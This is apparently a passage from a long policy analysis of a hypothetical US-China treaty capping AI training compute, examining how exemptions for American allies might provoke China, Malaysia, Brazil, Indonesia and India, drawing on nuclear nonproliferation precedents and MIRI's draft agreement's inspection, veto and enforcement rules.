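The last row implies that an ally that joined and cheated would give China a better legal case than one that never joined, even if both trained the same model on the same chips. American lawyers might therefore prefer to leave a difficult partner out of the agreement, which would reduce Washington's legal exposure without limiting the partner's computing.

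China could also argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it signed. The International Court of Justice has interpreted this excuse narrowly, and in 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to get out of a treaty with Slovakia about dams on the Danube. An exemption that China knew about when it signed could hardly count as an unforeseen change.

A court might never rule on whether the exemptions were a material breach. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state to notify the other parties and normally wait three months before it suspends or ends a treaty over a breach, but China joined with a reservation to the article on settling such disputes in court. If China declared a material breach, the United States would deny it, and other governments would have to decide which of them to believe.

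Beijing might not need to allege a breach, because arms treaties commonly let members withdraw. A member of the NPT may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and those events can include a non-member's actions. In 2018 President Trump complained that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles restrained Washington and Moscow while China, which had never joined, kept building such missiles. The United States left in August 2019, formally because of a Russian violation. After Trump's complaint, Washington would find it awkward to tell China that a non-member's behaviour was no reason to leave a treaty.

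### How Moscow and Beijing treated earlier exceptions

During the Cold War, Moscow had the same reason to worry about America's friends. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded, each restraining its own friends because it expected the other to do the same. As Hal Brands explains their argument in Maddux and Macdonald, the arrangement also depended on most other states complying voluntarily, which they would do only if they expected the great powers to stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons.

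In return for cooperating, Moscow wanted West Germany to renounce the bomb, and Washington pressed the West Germans for years to do so. Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman understate how much this mattered. They attribute the superpowers' collusion largely to France's quarrel with NATO and the split between Moscow and Beijing, while Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a German bomb. He also thinks the superpowers came to terms because the Soviet Union was catching up with the American arsenal, leaving each side vulnerable to the other. If he is right, China may have less power than Moscow had to bargain over American partners, because it is well behind the United States in computing.

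The Soviet Union accepted less than a complete ban on West German involvement with nuclear weapons. American warheads stayed in West Germany, and German crews trained to deliver them in a war. The United States held that the NPT forbade handing over control of the weapons but not stationing them abroad, and the Soviet Union signed in 1968 knowing this. China now condemns these arrangements as contrary to the NPT but has not left the treaty over them. China might similarly tolerate large data centres in an allied country if it could be sure who controlled them.

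India is a closer test of how China responds when Washington obtains an exception for a partner. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, was formed after India's 1974 nuclear explosion. Its rules bar members from selling reactors or fuel to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that keeps some of its nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. The group decides by consensus, so China could have blocked the exemption, but it allowed it after some hesitation.

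When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built Pakistan one power reactor and agreed to build another. After 2008 it supplied two more at the same site, Chashma, and two much larger ones near Karachi. Work on a fifth Chashma reactor began at the end of 2024. Chinese officials said a pre-2004 agreement with Pakistan covered the sales, which Washington disputed. They did not argue that India's exemption had released China from the rules. China remains in the group and has opposed India's admission as a full member.

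China therefore responded to an exception for an American partner by helping a partner of its own, and it kept to the rest of the rules. It is uncertain how much the exemption contributed to the sales, because China had been helping Pakistan's nuclear industry for decades and might have built the reactors anyway. The exemption also did China little direct harm, since Indian power stations don't make American weapons more capable. Half a million chips rented to American labs, by contrast, would help China's main competitor.

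### Pax Silica and "exclusive groupings"

Beijing had a chance to object to an American-led AI coalition just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, signed a declaration in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the other nine as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

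More signatures may follow. *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (Pajhwok Afghan News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon after the ceremony. Ten days after the ceremony, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the government newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still listed the signatories as the United States and nine others.

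The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and the ports, power grids and networks that AI supply chains rely on. They proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and called for stronger enforcement of national rules against unwanted access to technology. They did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or any binding limit on exports to China (Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026)). The declaration does not name China, but its references to economic coercion and "non-market" practices leave little doubt that China is the target (Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

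The declaration shows how China reacts when the United States organises AI cooperation among its allies and partners and leaves China out. It does not exempt anyone from an AI limit, because no such limit exists. Nor did it exempt its signatories from American chip controls. BIS filed its rule requiring licences for Singapore the day after Singapore signed.

The official English text of the reply is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). A Bloomberg reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the presidents' meeting and whether China would raise it there. Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

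She made no threat, and the complaint was not new. In September, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had used almost the same words about an American plan to track AI-related cargo through Panama, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). In August, ministry spokesman Lin Jian had said that each country had the right to choose its partners. He was responding to a draft American letter warning 35 governments that joining China's rival AI framework would probably exclude them from Washington's coalition (ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026)).

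Three days after Mao's reply, Xi met Trump as planned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The three governments still see some value in the kind of cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe, at least for nuclear weapons, but their declaration did not mention AI.

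Commentary in the Chinese press emphasises self-reliance more than retaliation. Zhang (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, wrote that China would not close itself off because others were doing so, but would not let others control its key technologies. The column also cites a Spanish think tank's judgement that the original Pax Silica declaration was a political signal rather than a new set of policies.

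Beijing could stay calm about a declaration that set no binding export limits, and there was no AI limit for it to abandon in response. Its calm in November is therefore only weak evidence of how it would react to an exemption that gave American labs 50% more computing power.

### Sincere grievance or pretext?

China would probably have good reason to stay in an agreement like the invented one, even with the exemption. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies owned about 14 times as much AI computing as all Chinese companies combined. A ratio of 1.5 would be much better for China. The million-chip cap would be close to what Chinese companies already owned, while the American companies would have to give up more than nine-tenths of theirs.

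No American president is likely to accept those numbers. A cap that Washington would accept would probably be closer to what each side already has, so China would gain less from it and lose less by withdrawing. China would then find an exemption for US allies harder to accept.

States sometimes accept unequal limits. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels, compared with 525,000 for the United States. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan stayed in the treaty for more than a decade, but officers who had resented the lower limit from the start gained influence, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An exemption for an American partner could give Chinese opponents of an AI agreement a similar complaint.

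Beijing could sincerely worry that a small exemption would grow. The partner's 500,000 chips might become 5 million, and if inspectors could not get in, Chinese officials would have no reliable way to find out. But a government that had already decided to race would also have reason to cite the same chips, because it could then blame Washington for the agreement's collapse.

A sincere grievance and an excuse would look alike in a press statement, but China's conduct might show which it was. A government with a sincere grievance should be interested in a remedy, such as counting the rented chips against the American cap. If Beijing rejected every remedy, or followed each one it got with a new demand, the exemption was probably an excuse. Satellite images would also help, because a very large data centre takes a year or more to build. If they showed that China had begun one beyond its allowance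 before the partner's exemption became an issue, the exemption could not have been the cause.

Washington would have to make this judgement amid suspicion. Four days before her remarks on Pax Silica, Mao accused American officials of fabricating stories about Chinese spies as "a pretext for imposing technology restrictions". In the same reply, she asked for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

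If reciprocity let each side exempt its friends, Pakistan would be the obvious candidate for China's protection, given the reactors China has supplied it. Russia might be another, since Western governments restrict the chips it can buy. China has also protected North Korea, though inconsistently. It voted repeatedly for UN sanctions over the North's nuclear and missile tests between 2006 and 2017, then vetoed new ones in 2022.

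None of China's partners could give it as much computing power as the Gulf could give the United States. Even if China sent a partner a tenth of the chips Huawei is expected to make this year, the partner would receive about 88,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 500,000 for the exempt American partner. A cluster of that size could still pass 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, so shielding Pakistan would seriously weaken a strict training ban. Under a chip cap, it would raise China's effective limit by less than 9 per cent.

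China might therefore ask for a higher domestic limit. If the United States agreed to let China have 1.5 million chips, to match its own 1 million and its partner's 500,000, the two sides would be equal again, but their total would be 3 million chips instead of the 2 million they originally agreed on.

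## How would nonaligned states respond to selective leniency?

China could respond to an exemption for an American partner by demanding a higher limit for itself. Malaysia and Brazil have less bargaining power, but either could turn inspectors away or let a foreign developer train a forbidden model in its data centres. Most poorer countries could do little more than complain. How much American double standards endanger a limit therefore depends on whether these governments act on their objections or only voice them.

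About 120 states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which began in 1961 among governments that wanted to stay out of both Cold War blocs. Malaysia, Indonesia and India are members, but so are the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore. Brazil and China attend as observers. American leniency would therefore anger some members and benefit others.

### The complaint about Iran and Pakistan

The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney, in *America’s double standard on nuclear Islamism*, compares Washington's treatment of two Islamic republics. The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran although inspectors had verified that Iran was complying. It now wants Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, even under inspection, while Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich. In February 2026 it went to war with Iran.

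Pakistan built a nuclear arsenal and is still expanding it. This year American intelligence agencies listed Pakistan for the first time among the missile and nuclear threats to the American homeland, yet it remains a major non-NATO ally, and Washington asked it to host talks with Iran. Chellaney thinks Pakistan and Iran differ mainly in whether they have been useful to the United States, and that other governments will conclude they gain more by defying the rules than by complying.

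Sheheryar Bilal, a Pakistani academic based in Britain, replied in Modern Diplomacy's *The Case Against False Symmetry* that the two cases differ legally. Iran joined the NPT, promised not to build nuclear weapons, and hid facilities it had to declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. Pakistan never joined, so it never made that promise. Bilal also denied that Washington ignored A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied Iran's centrifuge designs. The United States sanctioned Khan's laboratory twice, intercepted a shipment of parts bound for Libya, and asked to question Khan, but Pakistan refused. Bilal conceded that Washington applies its rules inconsistently and never held Pakistan fully to account.

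Bilal is right about the treaty, but Pakistan was also subject to American sanctions laws that Reagan avoided applying by issuing waivers and certifications. Bilal's account of Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal also begins in April 2019, eleven months after President Trump withdrew the United States from it.

If Washington punishes states that violate an AI limit they signed but tolerates friendly states that never joined, a government that might want to train a large model later has a good reason not to sign. Malaysia or Brazil could reach that conclusion even without resentment.

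### What resentful governments did

Governments can stay in a treaty despite double standards, as most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, Israel's bomb was an open secret for decades, and India won an exemption from the nuclear trade rules in 2008. Yet in the treaty's first fifty years only North Korea announced that it was leaving, and it did so because it wanted a bomb of its own. The other members had practical reasons to stay, such as keeping their neighbours under inspection and avoiding American penalties.

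Some nonaligned states refused to do more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By 2024 about 140 states had brought it into force. Roughly fifty NPT members had not, though many of them had hardly any nuclear activity to inspect.

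Brazil and Egypt are more important holdouts, and both complain of unequal treatment. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming, and Egypt points to Israel. Brazil also has secrets to protect, since it designs its own centrifuges and wants a nuclear-powered submarine, so its complaint may partly be a pretext. Indonesia makes many of the same arguments about disarmament, but it accepted the protocol in 1999.

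Resentment has done more visible damage to the treaty's review conferences, which are usually held every five years. Six of the ten held between 1975 and 2022 ended without an agreed final declaration. Some of these disputes directly involved Israel's position. In 1995 Arab governments went along with extending the treaty permanently after the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but little came of the resolution. In 2015 Egypt and others wanted a deadline for a conference on the idea, and the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft declaration. Russia blocked the 2022 declaration over wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had seized.

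Inspections continued after each of these failures. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Malaysia and Indonesia later ratified it. This was a serious diplomatic protest, but it left their NPT obligations in place.

The nuclear record therefore suggests that nonaligned governments would mostly stay in an AI agreement they thought unfair, but refuse any further obligations. Such refusals could weaken an AI limit more than they weakened the NPT. A government that refuses the Additional Protocol still has to let inspectors account for its declared uranium and plutonium. An inspector checking an AI limit without access to a data centre's records might learn only that the building uses a lot of electricity.

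### Is it better to keep violations quiet?

Charges of hypocrisy may affect American voters more than foreign governments. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin ran survey experiments in which Americans read their government's criticism of another country. Some also read a reply accusing the United States of misdeeds. The reply reduced support for the American position, especially when the misdeed was recent and similar, and it made little difference which country made the accusation. If Washington had just excused Israel for an oversized training run, a president might find it harder to win public support for punishing Malaysia for a similar one. The experiments don't show whether Malaysia would become less willing to comply.

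A president might then prefer to hide a friendly government's violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken a set of rules, because governments that learn of one cheat may decide that others are cheating too and start preparing to do the same. Kissinger reasoned similarly when he settled for keeping Israel's bomb secret.

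The argument for keeping quiet about a violation is plausible for a weapon that its owner never tests or mentions. It is weaker for AI, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model usually wants customers. Mistral, for example, announced the size of Large 4 itself. Washington could keep quiet about a hidden Emirati military model, but if the secret leaked, other governments would learn of the violation and the American cover-up together. Publicising a breach and then doing nothing would probably be worse still, because other governments would learn that a member had cheated and that members could cheat without being punished.

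### Who could host a forbidden training run?

An AI limit could hold despite many hostile speeches at the United Nations, but it might fail if even one government with a large data centre refused to cooperate. The judgements in this table are rough.

| | Could it host a run above 10^24 FLOP? | What could it do besides protest? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes, in many commercial data centres | Check tenants slowly, or rent to developers avoiding the limit |
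| India | Yes | Train its own models |
| Brazil | Probably | Buy Chinese machines and restrict inspectors |
| Indonesia | Probably, at fewer sites | Offer new sites to foreign developers |
| Most other nonaligned states | No | Stay out of the agreement, or join a rival organisation |

The AI Diffusion Rule put all four named countries in its middle tier in January 2025. Washington dropped the rule before it became clear whether they would obey it. The licences BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and two others are a better test, but they are only a few weeks old.

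Malaysia has the most to lose from them. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The German news agency dpa reported that Chinese customers had been renting Nvidia computing power there. Two days after BIS filed the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with it. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

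By 1 December Johari was asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the controls (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The request could be sincere, or it could be a way to hand the work of enforcement back to the United States. Malaysia's actions once it has the names should show which.

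On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on what American companies make there, but would not stop Chinese or other investors from producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). This doesn't directly conflict with the November rule, which covers chips arriving at data centres, because he was talking about chips leaving Malaysian factories. He said Malaysia accepted the conditions because it had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries. A government that complies for that reason will probably keep complying while it needs American investment, however unfair it thinks the rules are.

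Malaysia could fully enforce the November rule and still host a training run that MIRI's draft would ban. At 40 per cent efficiency, a Chinese customer renting just under the rule's threshold of about 750 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. To stop such runs, Malaysian officials would have to ask every large tenant what it was computing, including tenants with no connection to China.

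Indonesia is already preparing its response to US export controls on AI chips. Its digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centre operators to know their customers and also to know what those customers use the computing for, which she called "Know Your Customer's Workload" (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). An inspector enforcing a training limit would want much the same information. Hafid also promised a unified national position and talks with Washington about how the licences would work.

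Indonesian officials know their bargaining position is weak. In July a deputy minister described the country as "nowhere" in the AI supply chain and said that others were using chokepoints as weapons (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026). In late November Nvidia stopped shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, although BIS still allows licensed sales. Days later, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

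### Brazil hedges

Brazil is the only Latin American country on the November list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no example of chips diverted through Brazil. According to the Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the most likely reason for Brazil's inclusion is a data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém.

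The Brazilian press complains partly about the rule's exemption for American-owned buyers. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, thinks the exemption could put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage in their own country. The rule could also delay a supercomputer that the Brazilian government wants for its own AI research. Queiroz expects it to need thousands of advanced processors. Even 2,000 H100s could reach MIRI's 10^24 threshold in about two weeks, so a strict limit might require inspections in Brazil.

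Brazil's government first responded by studying the rule's effects (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). It was more combative over American tariffs. That month it asked the World Trade Organization to investigate them, and it planned to try again in December after Washington blocked the first request (Galão, *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, 2026). The request didn't cover chips, and a case over chips would be harder to win because trade law lets governments restrict some exports for security reasons.

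Brazil had begun to reduce its dependence on the United States before the November rule. In August, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government planned to spend 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese (Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026)). Lula said that month that Brazil was ready for AI but would not try to compete with China or the United States (Abrão (2026), in *Lula defende soberania digital*). The rule could still lead Brazil to buy two Chinese machines instead, and Brazil's nuclear record suggests that it would be slow to let foreign inspectors examine either one.

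### India and China's rival organisation

A complaint about discrimination can fade once the country making it gets better terms, as India's did. Its leaders refused to join the NPT, and after the 1998 tests one of them denounced the system as "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later India accepted an exemption from nuclear trade restrictions that no other country outside the treaty had. Chellaney's essay does not mention the exemption, though it is at least as good an example of American favouritism as Pakistan.

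India's position on AI has changed faster. In less than two years it went from being in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier to signing the Pax Silica declaration with the United States, and BIS left it off the November list. A campaign by developing countries against American leniency would therefore lack India, the largest of them, and probably also the UAE and Qatar, which signed the same declaration.

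China is offering nonaligned states an alternative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Under Washington's draft letter of August 2026, governments would have to choose between a Chinese framework and the American coalition. Indonesia would rather not choose, and its coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, sees room for both countries' initiatives, according to Antara News.

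A government that can only protest would give up little by joining a Chinese-led organisation, and might gain training, free models and some influence over standards. Malaysia would need far more than that to give up American investment, and Huawei makes too few chips to fill Malaysia's data centres as well as China's. The organisation would most threaten an AI limit that China had refused to sign, because Beijing could then invite developers in member countries to ignore it. If China had signed, it could not encourage them to train forbidden models without breaking its own promise to Washington.

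## Could an agreement be designed so that allies are not let off?

American favouritism would do less damage if the agreement's own rules determined what happened to an ally that broke them. The most detailed rules so far are in MIRI's draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this draft, the United States could block a penalty against a partner but could not approve what the partner had done, and China would have several ways to retaliate.

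An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips and coordinate monitoring, but either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

### A partner that has signed

Suppose the UAE has joined the agreement, and a state institute in Abu Dhabi uses 50,000 H100s to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level where the ban begins. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the institute would have to deceive or defy them.

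Once China complains, the UAE has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, China can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The UAE must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours, though it can object to particular inspectors. Even if the Council agreed instantly, six days could pass between the complaint and the visit, about as long as the institute would need to finish the run at 40 per cent efficiency. China could save most of that time by skipping the inquiry and requesting the inspection at once.

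But if the American member refuses, a challenge inspection cannot go ahead. The Council must also find a violation before it can demand extra monitoring, make the UAE give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word, so a lawyer might argue that finding a violation is reactive and doesn't need consensus. Even then, the Council has only two members, so a majority would still require the American vote.

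The draft doesn't require a member to abstain when its ally is accused. The UN Charter requires abstention in some Security Council disputes, but only by the parties themselves, and the Security Council has rarely applied this rule in recent decades. The draft allows new members to join MIRI's Council, but that would add vetoes, so France could block a finding about Mistral if it had a seat.

Washington would find it hard to keep quiet about an ally's breach, the way Nixon kept quiet about Israel's bomb, because the technical body must give both the United States and China everything it collects. Washington also could not legalise the training run afterwards on its own, because the technical body would have to authorise an exception to the training ban and China could veto it.

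China could also retaliate without leaving the agreement. Every sale of AI chips needs the technical body's authorisation, which members normally get. On a plain reading of the veto, China could block the UAE's next shipment by itself. Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve lawful training runs, including runs in the United States. China could also hold up sales of chipmaking machines to American factories, since those sales need the Council's consensus. It could then offer to stop obstructing in exchange for a finding against Abu Dhabi.

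### When China could act alone

Article XII of the draft gives China a much more dangerous option. Any member with "credible evidence" that a state is working towards superintelligence may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. China would not need the Council's permission. It also would not have to prove that the UAE wanted superintelligence, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as having that aim.

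The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, China would first have to try milder steps, such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. But if a run takes only six days, China could call almost any case an emergency. The Council reviews each action afterwards, and China could block a ruling against itself, just as the United States could block one against the UAE.

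Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. An American president would be very unlikely to keep that promise if a Chinese missile hit a building run by Oracle. Fear of such a strike might deter a partner from cheating, but carrying one out would be a reckless response to a small breach.

*The Closing Window* (2026) is more hopeful about enforcement in general, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules. That is plausible when the violator is a hostile state, but less so when it is an ally. American presidents feared the spread of nuclear weapons and still let Israel keep its bomb.

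### A partner that has not signed

If the UAE had stayed out, China could not open an inquiry against it, and the UAE would have no duty to admit inspectors. But the rules on chip sales would be stricter. The technical body would normally refuse sales to a non-member, and China could veto an exception. If Washington let Nvidia ship chips anyway, the United States would itself be breaking the agreement.

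| Step | The UAE has signed | The UAE has not signed | What Washington can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a large training run | American and Chinese inspectors must both agree | None needed | Refuse approval, but not grant it |
| Inquiry | Explanation due in five days | None, though China could complain about American conduct | Nothing |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours | No duty to admit anyone | Block it |
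| Finding and penalty | Possible | No finding procedure for outsiders | Block it |
| New chips | Normally approved | Normally refused | Block a sale, but not force one through |
| Protective action by China | Allowed | Allowed | Object afterwards |

Members also promise to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against dangerous AI development by non-members. The United States might therefore break the agreement just by shielding the UAE, but the UAE could keep using the chips it already had.

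### Penalties that need no vote

The most direct way to overcome Washington's veto is to have each penalty take effect unless both powers agree to stop it. For example, if the technical body reported that a run in one country had passed the limit, chip shipments to that country could stop ten days later.

Governments have previously accepted rules under which enforcement goes ahead unless members agree to stop it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has adopted dispute rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But the United States later weakened that system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until, in December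 2019, too few remained to hear cases.

An AI version would work only if neither the United States nor China could veto the technical report that triggers the penalty. Otherwise Washington would block the report. A wrongly accused country would also lose its chips while the two powers argued, and China might refuse to lift a penalty on Japan until it got an unrelated concession. Having each penalty expire after a year, with renewal only after a new report, would limit that problem.

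Washington would probably dislike this remedy more than any other. Congress usually let presidents waive the sanctions in its nuclear laws, but under this remedy the president would need Beijing's agreement to grant a waiver. Allies might object even more strongly, because China would gain a say over their chip supply.

### Deciding whose computing it is

Another approach is to make each power responsible for the computing its companies control anywhere in the world. MIRI's draft forbids a member to allow illegal training by any entity "within its jurisdiction", but doesn't make clear whether an Oracle site in Abu Dhabi would be under American jurisdiction, Emirati jurisdiction or both. By contrast, MIRI says the ban on assisting forbidden research would apply to a member's citizens and companies wherever they are.

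A clearer definition would make a forbidden run at Stargate UAE an American violation, and Washington already has the legal power to give Oracle orders. The rule would have to cover companies that operate or rent a site as well as those that own it. Otherwise, companies would put the chips in a local partner's name. The rule would not cover Mistral or an Emirati institute with its own machines. American officials could also complain that it burdened the United States more than China, since American companies own far more of the world's computing power than Chinese companies do.

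Negotiators could go further and count all of a partner's chips against its patron's ceiling. In the earlier example, each power could have a million chips and an American partner had 500,000. Under this rule, the United States could keep only 500,000 at home. Every chip sold to Abu Dhabi would leave American developers with one fewer in Texas, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have a reason to lobby for fewer chip sales to the Gulf. This rule would change Washington's incentives more than any of the other remedies.

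It would also be awkward to negotiate. Germany would dislike having its public supercomputers counted as part of the American allowance, and India would refuse to be on either side's list. A partner could also threaten to buy more chips whenever it wanted a favour from Washington. *The Closing Window* points out that relying on two powers to bring in their allies becomes less viable if AI development spreads or more states stop aligning with either. Counting chips also does little to enforce a ban on large training runs, because a partner could break the ban while its patron was well under the chip ceiling.

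### Inspectors from other countries

A penalty imposed without a vote depends on a credible technical report. Inspectors from third states, perhaps Switzerland or Brazil, would be harder to dismiss as friends of the United States or spies for China. They could also inspect Taiwan's chip factories in place of Chinese inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart think, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments gave access, while most of the more technical methods need years of research. Inspectors would count chips, install cameras and check the operator's register of how each chip had been used. The operator would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

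That is a demanding standard. At 40 per cent efficiency, 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100 chip-hours. A site with 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of them to rule out a computation of that size. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would make their job much easier, because the site could not reach it in a month even if it used every chip.

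An agreement could also make large training runs physically difficult. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run an existing one for customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips with very slow links between them. An ally could then run models for its hospitals and banks, but efficient training across the whole site would be impractical. The United States would not have to vote to penalize the ally, as long as inspectors made sure the links stayed slow.

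Scher and colleagues mention a harsher possibility, in which American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. If partners' sites had these switches too, China could disable them without bombing them. But Japan, for example, would surely refuse to give Beijing the power to shut down computers its economy relied on.

Neutral inspectors cannot overcome a veto, and few people outside the two leading AI powers have the skills to detect disguised AI training. Israel would reject inspectors from governments that do not recognise it. American companies would worry about trade secrets, whoever the inspectors were.

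### Rewards and trade pressure

An ally is more likely to accept all this if it gets something in return. MIRI proposes giving members access to supervised computing for useful work, with technical help for poorer members. An agreement that caps chips could also reserve part of the American allowance for allies that comply. If 100,000 of the million American chips went to them, an ally that cheated would lose valuable computing power without a dispute over troops or arms.

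Forethought, a research group, expects countries such as Britain and Japan to fall far behind if American companies develop superintelligence, and advises them to bargain while Washington needs their help against China. A US-China agreement would weaken that bargaining position, so allies would want their share of chips written into the treaty before it is signed. Washington might refuse because those chips would come out of American companies' allotment. If the allies' chips did not count toward the American ceiling, China would again face an exempt American partner. An ally might also doubt that its access to computing in Texas would survive a change of president.

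MIRI would add trade pressure to the chip embargo on countries that stay out. Members would ban imports of AI services developed in those countries and restrict the supply of materials to their AI industries. An import ban could hurt Mistral, which needs foreign customers, but it would hardly affect a military model that Israel built for its own use.

Middle powers could also start a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Under one published plan, it would begin work once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. Each breach of an agreed limit would trigger a predetermined response from every member at once, rising from tighter export controls to a full economic embargo. The country facing these measures would have to spread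 its retaliation across the whole group.

This would take the decision about an American ally away from the White House, and the coalition could aim the same measures at the United States. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea easily pass 20 per cent of world GDP but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several large developing countries to meet the population requirement. The United States could also press members one at a time, by offering South Korea better security terms or threatening German carmakers with tariffs. A smaller group that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan might have more leverage because it could withhold machines and chips, but those three depend heavily on American goodwill.

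### What the 2026 bills would cover

Washington could be held answerable for its companies abroad only if American law reached them. In early December, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

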